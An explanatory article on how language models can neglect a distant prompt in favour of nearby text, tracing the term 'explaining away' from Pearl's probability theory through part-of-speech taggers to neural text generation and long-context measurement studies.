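# Explaining away in language models: how nearby text displaces a distant prompt

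## How a language model uses a prompt to predict the next token

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and can generate text one small piece at a time. Most uses begin with a prompt, such as a question, an instruction, a document to summarise or the premise of a story. The output should depend on the prompt, but sometimes the words the model has just written predict the next word so well that the prompt gets hardly any weight, and the text drifts off topic or becomes generic. Researchers call this failure explaining away, a term from probability theory.

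A language model can write a story that has little to do with its premise. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, collected 303,358 pairs of premises and stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction based on premises that others post. The average premise has 28 words and the average story about 735. See, Pappu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, then ran two models on premises from this collection. In one premise, "you" have just discovered England's biggest secret, which is that the queen's life gets longer every time people say "long live the queen". The human author wrote as Charles Windsor, heir to the throne, on his deathbed while his mother is still alive and well. The Fusion Model, which Fan and colleagues had designed to tie stories more closely to their premises, produced a narrator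 who has no idea when his or her father will visit, who was always so excited and so scared, and who had to go back to work. The sentences are fluent enough, but they don't mention the queen, England or the secret, and they could follow almost any premise in the collection.

The other model in the comparison was the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given the same premise, it wrote clumsily about a queen of England who is not allowed to die. So a language model can do the task, at least to that modest standard, and the father's visit needs an explanation.

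### Tokens and the chain rule

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split. For example, one tokeniser splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). A fixed vocabulary lists every token the model can produce, and GPT-2's has 50,257 entries.

Write x for the prompt and y for the output, a sequence of T tokens y_1, y_2, and so on up to y_T. The probability of the whole output given the prompt is then a product with one factor per token:

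p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_<t), with t running from 1 to T

Here y_<t is the output prefix, the tokens of the output before position t. The factorization is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any distribution over text. A model that can compute each factor can therefore score a finished text by multiplying the factors. It can also write a new text by choosing y_1, adding it to the input, choosing y_2, and so on.

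*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the procedure with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model first assigns a probability to "Charles" given the question, and then to "Darwin" given the question and "Charles". If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.95, the probability of "Charles Darwin" is their product, 0.57. The question affects the second probability too, since a model given only "Charles" might just as well predict "Dickens".

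Van Duijn and colleagues explain that an n-gram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the n − 1 words before it, which keeps the counting manageable. In a trigram model (n = 3), the prompt has no direct influence from the third word of the output onwards. Current models have no such cut-off until the text outgrows their context window, the maximum number of tokens they can process at once. The window was 1,024 tokens for the GPT-2 model above, and current windows are far longer. So when a short prompt has little effect on a modern model's output, the formula is not the cause.

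### Logits and softmax

At each step the network computes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(w) = exp(u_w) / Σ exp(u_v), with the sum over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The ratio of two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The logit for "all" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", so "all" is exp(0.3), or about 1.35, times as probable. A prompt can therefore affect the next token only by changing these differences.

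### Attention

In most current models, the prompt affects the logits through attention, the central operation of the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this network design. A transformer represents each token position as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors over many layers. At each layer, attention lets a position take in information from other positions.

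It does so by computing a weighted average. From the vector at position i the network derives a query q_i, and from the vector at each position j a key k_j and a value v_j. The dot product of query and key measures how relevant position j is to position i. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the weights determine how much of each value goes into the result:

α_ij = softmax of (q_i · k_j / √d), taken over all positions j ≤ i

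a_i = Σ α_ij v_j, summed over the same positions

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights sum to one, so a position can gain weight only if others lose some.

The condition j ≤ i makes this causal self-attention, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforce it with a mask that sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax converts to a weight of zero. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the token it is supposed to predict.

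Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, illustrate the purpose of the weights with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". To represent "it", the network needs information from both "chicken" and "road", because at that point the pronoun could still refer to either. A transformer has several attention heads in every layer, which compute such averages in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The original design had eight heads per layer. One head may put nearly all its weight on the previous word while another puts weight on tokens hundreds of positions back.

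The model computes the logits for the next token from the final vector at the last position. Information from the prompt can reach that position directly, when an attention head there puts weight on the prompt, or indirectly, through an intermediate position that attended to the prompt at an earlier layer. The prompt can therefore influence the prediction even when the last position puts little direct weight on it.

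### Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models

Designers connect the prompt to the output in two main ways. Vaswani and colleagues built their transformer for translation, as an encoder-decoder. The encoder network processes the source text, and the decoder network generates the output. Each decoder layer has two attention operations. Causal self-attention covers the output so far. Cross-attention takes its queries from the decoder but its keys and values from the encoder, so its weights cover only the source text and sum to one over it, however long the output becomes.

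A decoder-only model, such as GPT, Claude or Llama, uses a single network to process the prompt and output as one sequence. The prompt comes first and the same self-attention covers both, so the model treats the prompt simply as earlier text. In 2019, See and colleagues adapted GPT-2 to write stories by joining each premise to its story with a special token between them and continuing training on the result. *Improving Neural Story Generation by Targeted Common Sense Grounding*, also from 2019, describes the same approach with plain concatenation and notes that the resulting model can generate its own premise if it receives none.

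In a decoder-only model, the prompt and the output so far share a fixed total of attention, so the prompt's share tends to shrink as the output grows. For example, when a 28-token premise is followed by 700 tokens of story, the premise makes up under 4 per cent of the 728 positions. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2023) describe this dilution in *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* and call it the "attention degeneration problem".

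Cross-attention removes that competition, but it does not guarantee that the source has any effect. The decoder still combines information from the source with information from its own output, and training may leave the source's contribution small. The Fusion Model is an encoder-decoder, though it uses convolutions (filters that slide over neighbouring words) where a transformer would rely on attention alone. It had a separate channel to the premise about the queen, but it generated text about a father.

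### Cross-entropy, perplexity and teacher forcing

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the tokens of real text more probable. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_<t)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. If the next word in the phrase above is "all", to which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the loss at that step is 0.82 nats. If the next word is "that", with a probability of 0.08, the loss is 2.53 nats. In an encoder-decoder model, the loss is summed over the output tokens only. A decoder-only model that trains on the joined sequence of prompt and output, as Fu and colleagues describe it, also learns to predict the prompt tokens.

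Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. A perplexity of 30 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 30 options. On held-out stories, See and colleagues measured perplexities of 37.54 for the Fusion Model and 31.54 for GPT-2, which correspond to losses of 3.63 and 3.45 nats per word. They measured perplexity per word because the two models split text into tokens differently, so their per-token perplexities can't be compared. Both figures are averages over all the words of a story, so they don't measure how much the premise contributed to the predictions.

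During training, the output prefix y_<t always comes from the training text. If the model gives "the" a higher probability than "all" where the text has "all", the training program records the loss and uses "all" in the prefix for the next prediction. This method, called teacher forcing, lets the model learn from every position of a text at once, but the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. When it generates text, y_<t consists entirely of tokens that it produced.

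### Decoding

The decoding method is the rule for picking a token from the model's probability distribution at each step of generating text.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the best continuation after A has probability 0.3 and the best after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding takes A and produces a sequence with probability 0.18, while the best sequence starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial outputs, say the five most probable. At each step it extends all of them and again keeps the five most probable. It can still miss the most probable sequence because it discards most sequences early.

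The alternative is to sample, drawing the next token at random according to its probability. Each unlikely token is rarely drawn, but a vocabulary of 50,000 holds so many of them that one turns up fairly often and spoils the sentence. Top-k sampling therefore keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The story about the father was generated this way, with k = 10. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more candidates when the probability is spread over more tokens. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) used it with p = 0.9 to produce stories from GPT-2. Sampling can also be adjusted with temperature, a constant that divides all logits before the softmax. Values below one shift probability toward the most probable tokens.

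Applied to the four-word example, the methods give these chances of selection:

| Method | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

All of these methods start from the model's probabilities. They can sharpen or trim the distribution, but if the prompt has not affected the logits, changing k or p will not make the output depend on the prompt.

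### Two sources of information

At every step, the model can attend to both the prompt x and the preceding text y_<t. In principle, using the prompt lowers the loss, because the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of real text, and real stories depend on their premises. Yet the Fusion Model had the queen's secret in its input for every word it wrote about the father. Why would a model make full use of y_<t but underuse x, so that its prediction p(y_t | x, y_<t) is too close to p(y_t | y_<t), the prediction with no prompt?

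## What explaining away means, from probability theory to text generation

In probability theory, explaining away is a pattern of correct reasoning about causes. When an event has two possible causes, learning that one of them occurred makes the other less likely. The computer scientist Judea Pearl described the pattern in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). The variant "explanation away" means the same thing. Text generation researchers borrowed the term, but they use it for several different faults.

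### Pearl's pattern

Suppose a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and for no other reason. On any given morning each fault has a probability of 0.1. The faults are independent, so finding one gives no information about the other. The probability that neither is present is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the car fails to start with probability 0.19.

One morning it fails. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a flat battery:

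p(flat | no start) = p(no start | flat) × p(flat) / p(no start) = 1 × 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53

The driver then checks the tank and finds it empty. An empty tank stops the car whether or not the battery is flat, so the failure is no longer evidence about the battery, and the probability of a flat battery returns to 0.1. If the driver had found fuel in the tank, that probability would have risen to 1.

The probability of a flat battery returns all the way to 0.1 only because either fault always stops the car. If each fault stopped it four times in five, the probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.53 and then fall to 0.12. It would stay slightly above 0.1 because the car is more likely to stop with two faults than with one.

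The two faults are independent, and they compete as explanations only once the car fails to start. A driver who then finds the tank empty is right to lower the probability of a flat battery from 0.53 to 0.1.

### Label bias and observation bias

Several papers on neural text generation take the term from Klein and Manning, in *Conditional Structure versus Conditional Estimation in NLP Models* (2002), who studied part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling every word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They compared two taggers. Write o_i for the word at position i and s_i for its tag. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats the tags as if they produced the words:

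p(s, o) = ∏ p(s_i | s_{i−1}) p(o_i | s_i)

A maximum-entropy Markov model (MEMM) predicts each tag from the previous tag and the current word:

p(s | o) = ∏ p(s_i | s_{i−1}, o_i)

The second formula has much the same form as a language model's p(y_t | x, y_<t), because both predictions depend on an input and on earlier output.

Other researchers had already suspected that MEMMs had a defect called label bias. Hannun (2019), in *The Label Bias Problem*, traces the first record of it to Léon Bottou's 1991 doctoral thesis, and the name to a 2001 paper by Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira. At every step of an MEMM, the probabilities of the possible next tags sum to one, so all the probability that reaches a tag must pass on to its successors, however badly the next word fits. In Hannun's example, three states have four, two and one possible successors, and each state's successors are equally likely.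 A path keeps a quarter of its probability if it goes through the first state, half if it goes through the second, and all of it if it goes through the third. A search for the most probable path therefore favours the third state, even though the words have not affected any of these transitions.

The algebra of the softmax shows how the information disappears. Suppose the score of a candidate tag is the sum of two terms, f(s_i, o_i, s_{i−1}) for how well the tag fits and g(o_i, s_{i−1}) for how well the word fits the previous tag. The second term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels:

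exp(f + g) / Σ exp(f + g) = exp(f) / Σ exp(f), with the sums over all candidate tags

A surprising word could have been evidence that the previous tag was wrong, but that evidence is in g. Klein and Manning classify label bias as explaining away because the previous state explains the current one so well that the word has almost no effect.

They then checked whether label bias caused real tagging errors. If it did, tags with few likely successors should appear too often in the MEMM's output. They found no clear trend, and any slight tendency was in the opposite direction. Instead they found the reverse effect, which they named observation bias, where the current word predicts its own tag so well that the previous tag hardly matters.

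Their example is the sentence "All the indexes dove," in which "All" is a predeterminer, a word that comes before a determiner such as "the". In their data, "All" is a plain determiner in 106 of 135 occurrences and a predeterminer in only 26. The HMM still tags it correctly, because two determiners in a row are rare. But the MEMM tags "the" as a determiner with probability one whatever comes before it, so an unlikely pair of tags does not lower the tagging's probability. The MEMM therefore gives "All" its most common tag, assigning the wrong tagging a probability of about 0.74 and the right one about 0.27.

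This is Pearl's pattern, with the determiner tag on the second word as the effect and the previous tag and the word "the" as its two causes. If we knew only that the second tag was a determiner, a predeterminer before it would be much more likely. But the word "the" accounts for the tag by itself and cancels that inference, as the empty tank did for the battery. Klein and Manning confirmed this by keeping the second tag fixed and hiding the word, so that the model averaged over all the words that could appear there. The probability of the wrong tagging fell to about 0.003.

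They repeated the operation on every word that has only one possible tag. The MEMM's error rate fell from 10.8 to 9.5 per cent, and in the positions just before such words it fell from 17.1 to 15.0 per cent. The tagger improved when it had less information, which is hard to explain unless the hidden words had been displacing something useful. The change closed about two-thirds of the gap to the HMM, whose error rate was 8.8 per cent.

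### When competition for credit helps

Klein and Manning write that explaining away "can be good or bad". Their good case comes from a different task, using the surrounding words to infer whether "line" means, for example, a queue or a telephone line. They used a Naive Bayes model, in which each surrounding word contributes its own evidence for each sense, and set the strength of that evidence in two ways. Joint estimation counts how often each word occurs with each sense. Conditional estimation adjusts the strengths to make the correct senses as probable as possible given the words, on the same principle as a language model's cross-entropy training.

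The words "transatlantic" and "flowers" each occur once in the training data, both times with the telephone sense. Counting with smoothing, a standard correction for rare events, therefore makes each word twice as probable with the telephone sense as with the queue sense. Conditional estimation gives a ratio of 3.74 for "transatlantic" but only 2.05 for "flowers".

The difference comes from the sentences around the two words. "Flowers" occurs in a list of hotel luxuries that includes phones with more than one line, and "phone" occurs 191 times with the telephone sense of "line" and 4 times with the queue sense. "Transatlantic" occurs in a short sentence about a line that died, and "died" is weak evidence because it occurs only twice with the telephone sense and once with the queue sense.

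In a model of this kind, each example strengthens the words it contains in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to the correct sense. If "phone" has already raised p to 0.99, then 1 − p is only 0.01, and "flowers" gains little strength. If the other words in the second sentence leave p at 0.6, then 1 − p is 0.4, and "transatlantic" gains forty times as much. The model can therefore separate a probable clue from a probable coincidence, even though it has seen each word only once.

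Conditional estimation raised test accuracy from 73.6 to 76.2 per cent on a standard collection of ambiguous words, though it improved accuracy for only 15 of the 24 words. Klein and Manning suggest that competition between words helps explain why the method works even on small training sets, but the accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of that competition.

The same arithmetic can also do harm by keeping a useful predictor weak when a stronger one appears in every training example that contains it. If "flowers" were a good clue to the telephone sense, the model would still have learned almost nothing about it, because the only sentence that contained "flowers" also contained "phone".

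### From taggers to neural text generation

*The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) applied the term to neural sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one text into another, such as a long sentence into a short summary. The paper describes a failure in which highly predictive output prefixes explain away the input, "resulting in poor training", and gives this as one reason for noisy-channel scoring, which ranks an output partly by how probable it makes the input.

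Yu and colleagues suppose that in text generation the previous output displaces the input. They cite Klein and Manning for this failure, but that experiment is weak support, because in its taggers the input displaced the previous output. The effect Yu and colleagues describe corresponds to label bias, which Klein and Manning looked for and did not find. The two claims are compatible, since the direction depends on which source predicts better. A word usually narrows down its own tag far more than the previous tag does, but in running text the preceding words often leave only a few plausible choices for the next one.

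The fullest definition from this line of work is in a footnote to the lead author's doctoral thesis, *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (Yu, 2017). The footnote starts from the textbook pattern of several causes behind one effect and applies it to p(y_t | x, y_<t), with the input and the output prefix as the causes. It reports an observation that neural models depend too much on the prefix and ignore the input. In translation, this produces a fluent sentence that does not convey the meaning of the original. Yu uses "explaining away" for this symptom as well as for the textbook pattern, and connects the two by analogy, without a derivation.

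Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, extended the term "explaining away" to the continuation of a single text. They gave a recurrent neural network (RNN), which carries a running summary of the text from one word to the next, five sentences of a novel or a hotel review and had it write the next five. The network processes the opening and its continuation as one sequence, so the "input" is the part of the text further back. They give three reasons why RNNs make poor use of long-term context: explaining-away effects, training signals that shrink over long distances, and the lack of any built-in tendency to learn the structure of a discourse. They cite Yu and colleagues for explaining away and do not test it separately from the other two causes.

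In machine translation, Bhosale, Yee and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models not just for Pre-training* that modern neural models still suffered from explaining away, by which they mainly meant that the models could produce fluent output unrelated to the input. They also used the term for a more specific problem, explaining away "by the language model". Their system combines the scores of a translation model and a separate language model that never receives the source sentence, so the language model's score can favour a fluent sentence that has little to do with the source. This could happen even if the translation model had learned to use the source perfectly, because the problem arises when the system combines the scores.

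The clearest illustration comes from dialogue systems that help people book hotels and trains. *Pretraining the Noisy Channel Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where one hotel matches the user's request and the reply so far is "there is", but the model is still prone to continue with "no". This paper too uses the term mostly for the symptom, but is inconsistent about what the symptom is. The abstract links explaining away to a preference for short and generic replies, while the body lists the two as separate problems. The example supports separating them, because a reply that no hotel is available is false but not generic.

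Ding, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Attention that does not Explain Away*, use the term for a structural fault in the transformer. The attention weights at each output position sum to one, but no input position is guaranteed any of that weight. They count an input position as explained away if the total attention it receives from all positions in the next layer is less than 10⁻⁸. In a small model for answering questions about images, with one layer and one attention head, most input positions fell below that threshold. They propose normalising the weights twice, first for each input position and then for each output position, which guarantees every input a total weight of at least 1/S in a sequence of S positions.

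Ding and colleagues relate their definition to Pearl's pattern, since a few inputs account for the result and reduce the influence of the others. But the definition depends only on attention weights, so a position can count as explained away even if the remaining inputs don't supply its information. The position can be in the prompt or in the output prefix. They acknowledge that the effect may be harmless in summarisation, where the output is supposed to leave things out.

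Researchers also describe the symptom in other terms. *Coherence boosting* (2021) presents it as a training shortfall, in which large language models have "insufficiently learned" how distant words affect the next token. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes models that forget their prompt and attributes this to the prompt's shrinking share of attention.

### How far the analogy holds

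Klein and Manning traced both label bias and observation bias to independence assumptions. In their MEMM, a tag depends on the previous tag and the current word, so a later word cannot correct an earlier tag. They expected observation bias to be far weaker in a tagger that also used the next word as a feature.

A neural decoder makes no such assumption about the prompt. It has access to the whole prompt at every step, and Yu and colleagues point out that sequence-to-sequence models need the complete input before they can compute the probability of the first output token. The chain rule is also exact, so a model that computed every factor correctly would use the prompt correctly, however predictable the prefix made the next token. In the hotel example, it would give "no" a low probability after "there is" whenever the database contained a match.

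Like the MEMM, sequence-to-sequence models make the probabilities sum to one at each step. Hannun notes that they can therefore suffer from label bias, but adds that whether this matters in practice "remains to be seen". Label bias causes errors when decisive evidence arrives after a decision, because a path's probability can never rise again. It should cause less trouble here, because a prompt comes before the first word of the output and the model can take it into account from the start. The constraint matters more after a mistake. Once a reply begins "there is no", the probabilities of its continuations still sum to one, even though the database contradicts the reply.

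Unlike Pearl's causes, which were independent until someone observed the effect, the prompt and the output prefix are dependent from the start. A story's writer has read the premise, so the first fifty words usually contain a good deal of information about it. To that extent, the prefix can replace the prompt without losing information. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes that a piece of context should get credit only for information about the next token that the remaining context does not supply. By that rule, a premise that the story has already restated should get little credit, and it is not an error for a model to make little use of it.

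The direction of inference differs too. The driver reasoned from a known effect to its causes, whereas a model generating text is given both "causes", the prompt and the prefix, and predicts the effect. The prompt isn't uncertain, so the prefix can't make it less probable, and Pearl's pattern doesn't literally apply at this stage.

Explaining away applies better to training, where the next token is known and the unknown quantities are the model's parameters, which determine how strongly the prediction depends on the prompt and on the prefix. If the prefix already accounts for the token, the token is little evidence for a stronger dependence on the prompt. "Flowers" was in the same position once "phone" had accounted for the telephone sense. Teacher forcing supplies a correct prefix at every step, which makes the prefix more likely to account for the token.

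This competition for credit carries over from Klein and Manning to neural text generation, where it does lasting harm only when something limits learning. A model would learn to use any information the prompt adds beyond the prefix if it had unlimited data, could represent the true distribution and were trained to the lowest possible loss. Real training falls short of these conditions. Tokens that depend on the prompt and are hard to guess from the prefix may be too rare in the data. A network of limited size may do better on average by modelling local patterns, and training may end before the model learns the weaker dependence on the prompt.

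If limits of this kind are responsible, models trained to predict the next token should differ in how much they neglect the prompt. See and colleagues found such a difference between two storytelling models, GPT-2 and the Fusion Model. They gave each model a story with its true premise and nine others, and counted how often the true premise made the story most probable. A model that ignored the premise would succeed 10 per cent of the time. GPT-2 depended on the premise much more strongly than the Fusion Model, both in this test and in the stories it wrote, although both models had the premise available throughout. The comparison does not identify the cause, because GPT-2 had also trained on far more text. See and colleagues suggest that architecture may be a reason, since the Fusion Model's attention from story to premise is simpler, with no separate key and value vectors.

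## When ignoring distant text is an error and when it is correct

GPT-2 depended on the story premise more than the Fusion Model did, but the comparison does not show how much a good model would depend on it. The right amount varies from token to token. After "once upon a", almost every writer continues with "time" whatever the premise, so a model loses nothing by ignoring the premise there. But a premise about England's biggest secret makes "secret" much more likely after "the queen leaned over and told me her".

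### How much the prompt should matter

Information theory provides a measure of what the prompt adds to the output prefix. Write X for the prompt, Y_<t for the prefix and Y_t for the next token, all drawn from real text. The conditional mutual information is

I(Y_t; X | Y_<t) = H(Y_t | Y_<t) − H(Y_t | X, Y_<t)

Here H is the entropy, the lowest average loss any predictor can reach with the information after the bar. The difference is how much, in nats, adding the prompt to the prefix lowers a perfect predictor's average loss.

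Suppose the hotel assistant's reply so far is "there is". Half of all such replies continue with "no" and half with "one", and the search results in the prompt always determine which word comes next. Without the prompt, the best predictor gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The prompt reduces this loss to zero. A few words later, after "one hotel that matches your", the prompt reduces the loss by almost nothing.

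*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies the same formula to a model's predictions by replacing the true next token with one drawn from the model. It calls the result the model's memory of the distant text. When the distant text is the prompt, prompt neglect is how far the model's value falls below the true one.

A model can respond strongly to distant text and still not favour the right word. *Coherence boosting* gives the example of a conversation in which a woman introduces herself as Natasha, the other speaker forgets her name and asks for it again, and her reply begins "My name is". Given only the recent words, a dialogue model assigns "Natasha" a probability of 0.0042 per cent. Given the whole conversation, it assigns 1.7 per cent, but still ranks "Alex" slightly higher. The increase is a factor of about 400, or 6 nats,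 whereas near-certainty would require about 10 nats.

Both quantities in the definition are hard to compute because nobody knows the true distribution of text, and computing the model's memory requires averaging over many prompts that could have preceded the same prefix. Braverman and colleagues therefore derive an upper bound. For a recurrent network, they found that text more than 5 words back contributed at most 0.62 nats to the prediction, and text more than 30 words back at most 0.21.

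Most researchers use a simpler method. They run the model with and without the distant text and record how much the loss rises on real text. This rise, the model's gain from the distant text, measures useful dependence, so a model that reacts to its prompt in the wrong way gets no credit. But the gain has a bias of its own. Call the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss its excess loss. Then

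true value − gain = excess loss with the prompt − excess loss without it

A model that predicts badly without its prompt will therefore seem to use the prompt well. A model can easily predict badly in this case, because a story with its premise cut off may be unlike anything in the training data.

The definition also has to treat the prompt as a single unit. Suppose each part got credit only for what the rest does not supply, as in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*. Two exact copies of an instruction would then both score zero, because deleting either one changes nothing, even though deleting both might change the whole output.

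### Why most tokens need little distant text

A short prompt contains only a limited amount of information, and a long output has to share it. Adding up the conditional mutual information over all positions gives the total information that the output contains about the prompt, which cannot exceed the entropy of the prompt:

Σ I(Y_t; X | Y_<t) = I(Y; X) ≤ H(X)

The premises that Fan and colleagues collected average 28 words. If each word carries about 3.45 nats, which is GPT-2's average loss on the stories, a premise contains about 97 nats of information. Over a 735-word story, that is at most 0.13 nats per word, so even a perfect model would gain very little from the premise at a typical position.

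Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) prove a more general result in *Prediction with a Short Memory*. If the past and future of a sequence share I nats of mutual information, the best predictor that uses only the last ℓ observations has an average excess loss of at most I/ℓ. This is because when the short window leads to a bad prediction, the token that appears must carry information about the earlier past, and that token then enters the window. Since the past and future share only I nats, such surprises cannot continue for long.

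One of their examples is a source that repeats the same string of random binary digits forever. If the string has 1,000 digits, a predictor that knows it needs only the last 20, because they almost always identify the current position in the string. This holds even though each digit is a copy of the one 1,000 steps back, which looks like a very long-range dependence.

Sharan and colleagues read their theorem as "a kind of negative result" for language, because a predictor that uses only short segments can achieve a low average error even though no single short segment contains the main message of a narrative. They suggest testing models only at selected positions, or giving more credit for predicting less common words.

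### Minimal context length

*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang et al., 2025) measures how much recent text a prediction needs. It defines a token's minimal context length as the smallest number of preceding tokens a language model needs to predict that token correctly and confidently, which means ranking it first with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's.

They used three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B. Three of their six datasets contain shorter documents (Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia articles), and they used the first 1,000 tokens of each document. The other three contain government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, with 6,000 to 7,000 tokens per document. They drew 100 documents from each dataset and 100 positions from each document. At each position they first showed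 the model only the last 32 tokens, then widened the window in steps of 16 tokens, or 64 in the long documents, until the prediction was correct and confident. They hid the earlier tokens from the attention mechanism instead of deleting them, so the visible tokens kept their original position numbers.

In the long documents, 75 to 80 per cent of the sampled sequences needed at most the last 96 tokens. When the required length doubled, the number of sequences that needed it fell by a factor of about four to six in the shorter documents and about three to four in the long ones.

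The pattern does not seem to depend on the choice of text. Vakilian and colleagues found it in Wikipedia articles in eight languages, in medical and mathematical texts and in computer code. The distribution was also much the same for whole words, first pieces of words and later pieces, so the pattern is not a by-product of splitting words into tokens, which can make the end of a long word easy to predict from its beginning. Adjectives and adverbs needed distant text slightly more often than nouns and verbs.

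The 75 to 80 per cent is a share of only the tokens that the model already predicts correctly and confidently with the full context. The method excludes harder tokens, which may well be the ones that need distant text most. For example, it leaves out cases where a model neglects a premise and therefore predicts the wrong word.

The definition is also lenient, since it requires only that the top-ranked token stay the same. A short window might be enough to rank "secret" first while the full context would have doubled its probability. Vakilian and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test, which compares the whole distribution of next tokens under the short window with the distribution under the full context. It accepts the window only if the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, is below a threshold. With LLaMA-3, the share of sequences for which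 a short window was enough fell by about half:

| Text | Window | Correct, confident top token | Similar distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 tokens | 75.2% | 36.4% |
| News articles | 64 tokens | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| Wikipedia | 64 tokens | 78.2% | 31.7% |

With a threshold of 0.2, most sequences needed only a small part of their context. At 0.1, many of the shorter sequences needed nearly all of it. So distant text often shifts the probabilities without changing the most likely word. These shifts matter when a program samples from the distribution, as storytelling systems usually do.

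The same distance can be used to detect positions that need long context. The detector flags a position if the distance between the predictions from the last 32 tokens and those from the full context exceeds 0.6. In controlled tests, Vakilian and colleagues placed an answer either within the last 32 tokens or far back in the text. The distances for Mistral were mostly below 0.4 when the answer was close and above 0.7 when it was far away. On ordinary text, the detector found 80 to 90 per cent of the positions that a test that uses the true next token had marked as long-context, and wrongly flagged fewer than 10 per cent of the others. Because the detector does not need the true token, it can run during generation, and the decoding method TaBoo uses it there.

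However, the detector can identify a need for distant text only if the model responds to that text. A model that ignored its prompt completely would produce the same distribution with and without it. The distance would be zero, and the detector would label the position as one where local context is enough, even if the prompt was needed.

### Truncation and shuffling experiments

Earlier researchers had cut off or scrambled distant text to find out how much of it models used. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) tested an LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, on newspaper and Wikipedia text. Keeping only the last 150 tokens of the newspaper text, or the last 250 of the Wikipedia text, raised perplexity by just 1 per cent. The model needed only the last 10 tokens to predict determiners such as "the", but having more than 200 helped it predict infrequent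 words.

They then changed the text within this range. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing it with random text from the training set did. The network therefore used the distant words but ignored their order, and they describe the information it kept as a rough representation of the topic. Such a network could keep a story about a queen on royal subjects but would struggle to track who told the secret to whom.

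*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with a transformer that could take in 8,192 tokens. On books published before 1919, its perplexity stopped improving once it had about 2,000 tokens of context. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 tokens beyond that range made no notable difference overall.

A small group of tokens did benefit from distant text, although this was not visible in the average. For words that had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens back, predictions kept improving as the context grew to the full 8,192 tokens. The model could also use an earlier chapter heading to predict the next chapter's number. In one novel, the heading "Chapter IV" came 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10. Novels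 benefited from distant text more than magazines and collections did, as one would expect if a continuous plot creates more long-range dependence.

A flat loss curve alone does not show whether a model is behaving correctly or neglecting useful text. The loss may stop falling at 2,000 tokens of context because the earlier pages contain nothing more that would help, or because the model fails to use what they contain. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) notes that Sun and colleagues' finding agrees with a theorem by Sharan and colleagues that even a perfect predictor would gain little on average from a longer context.

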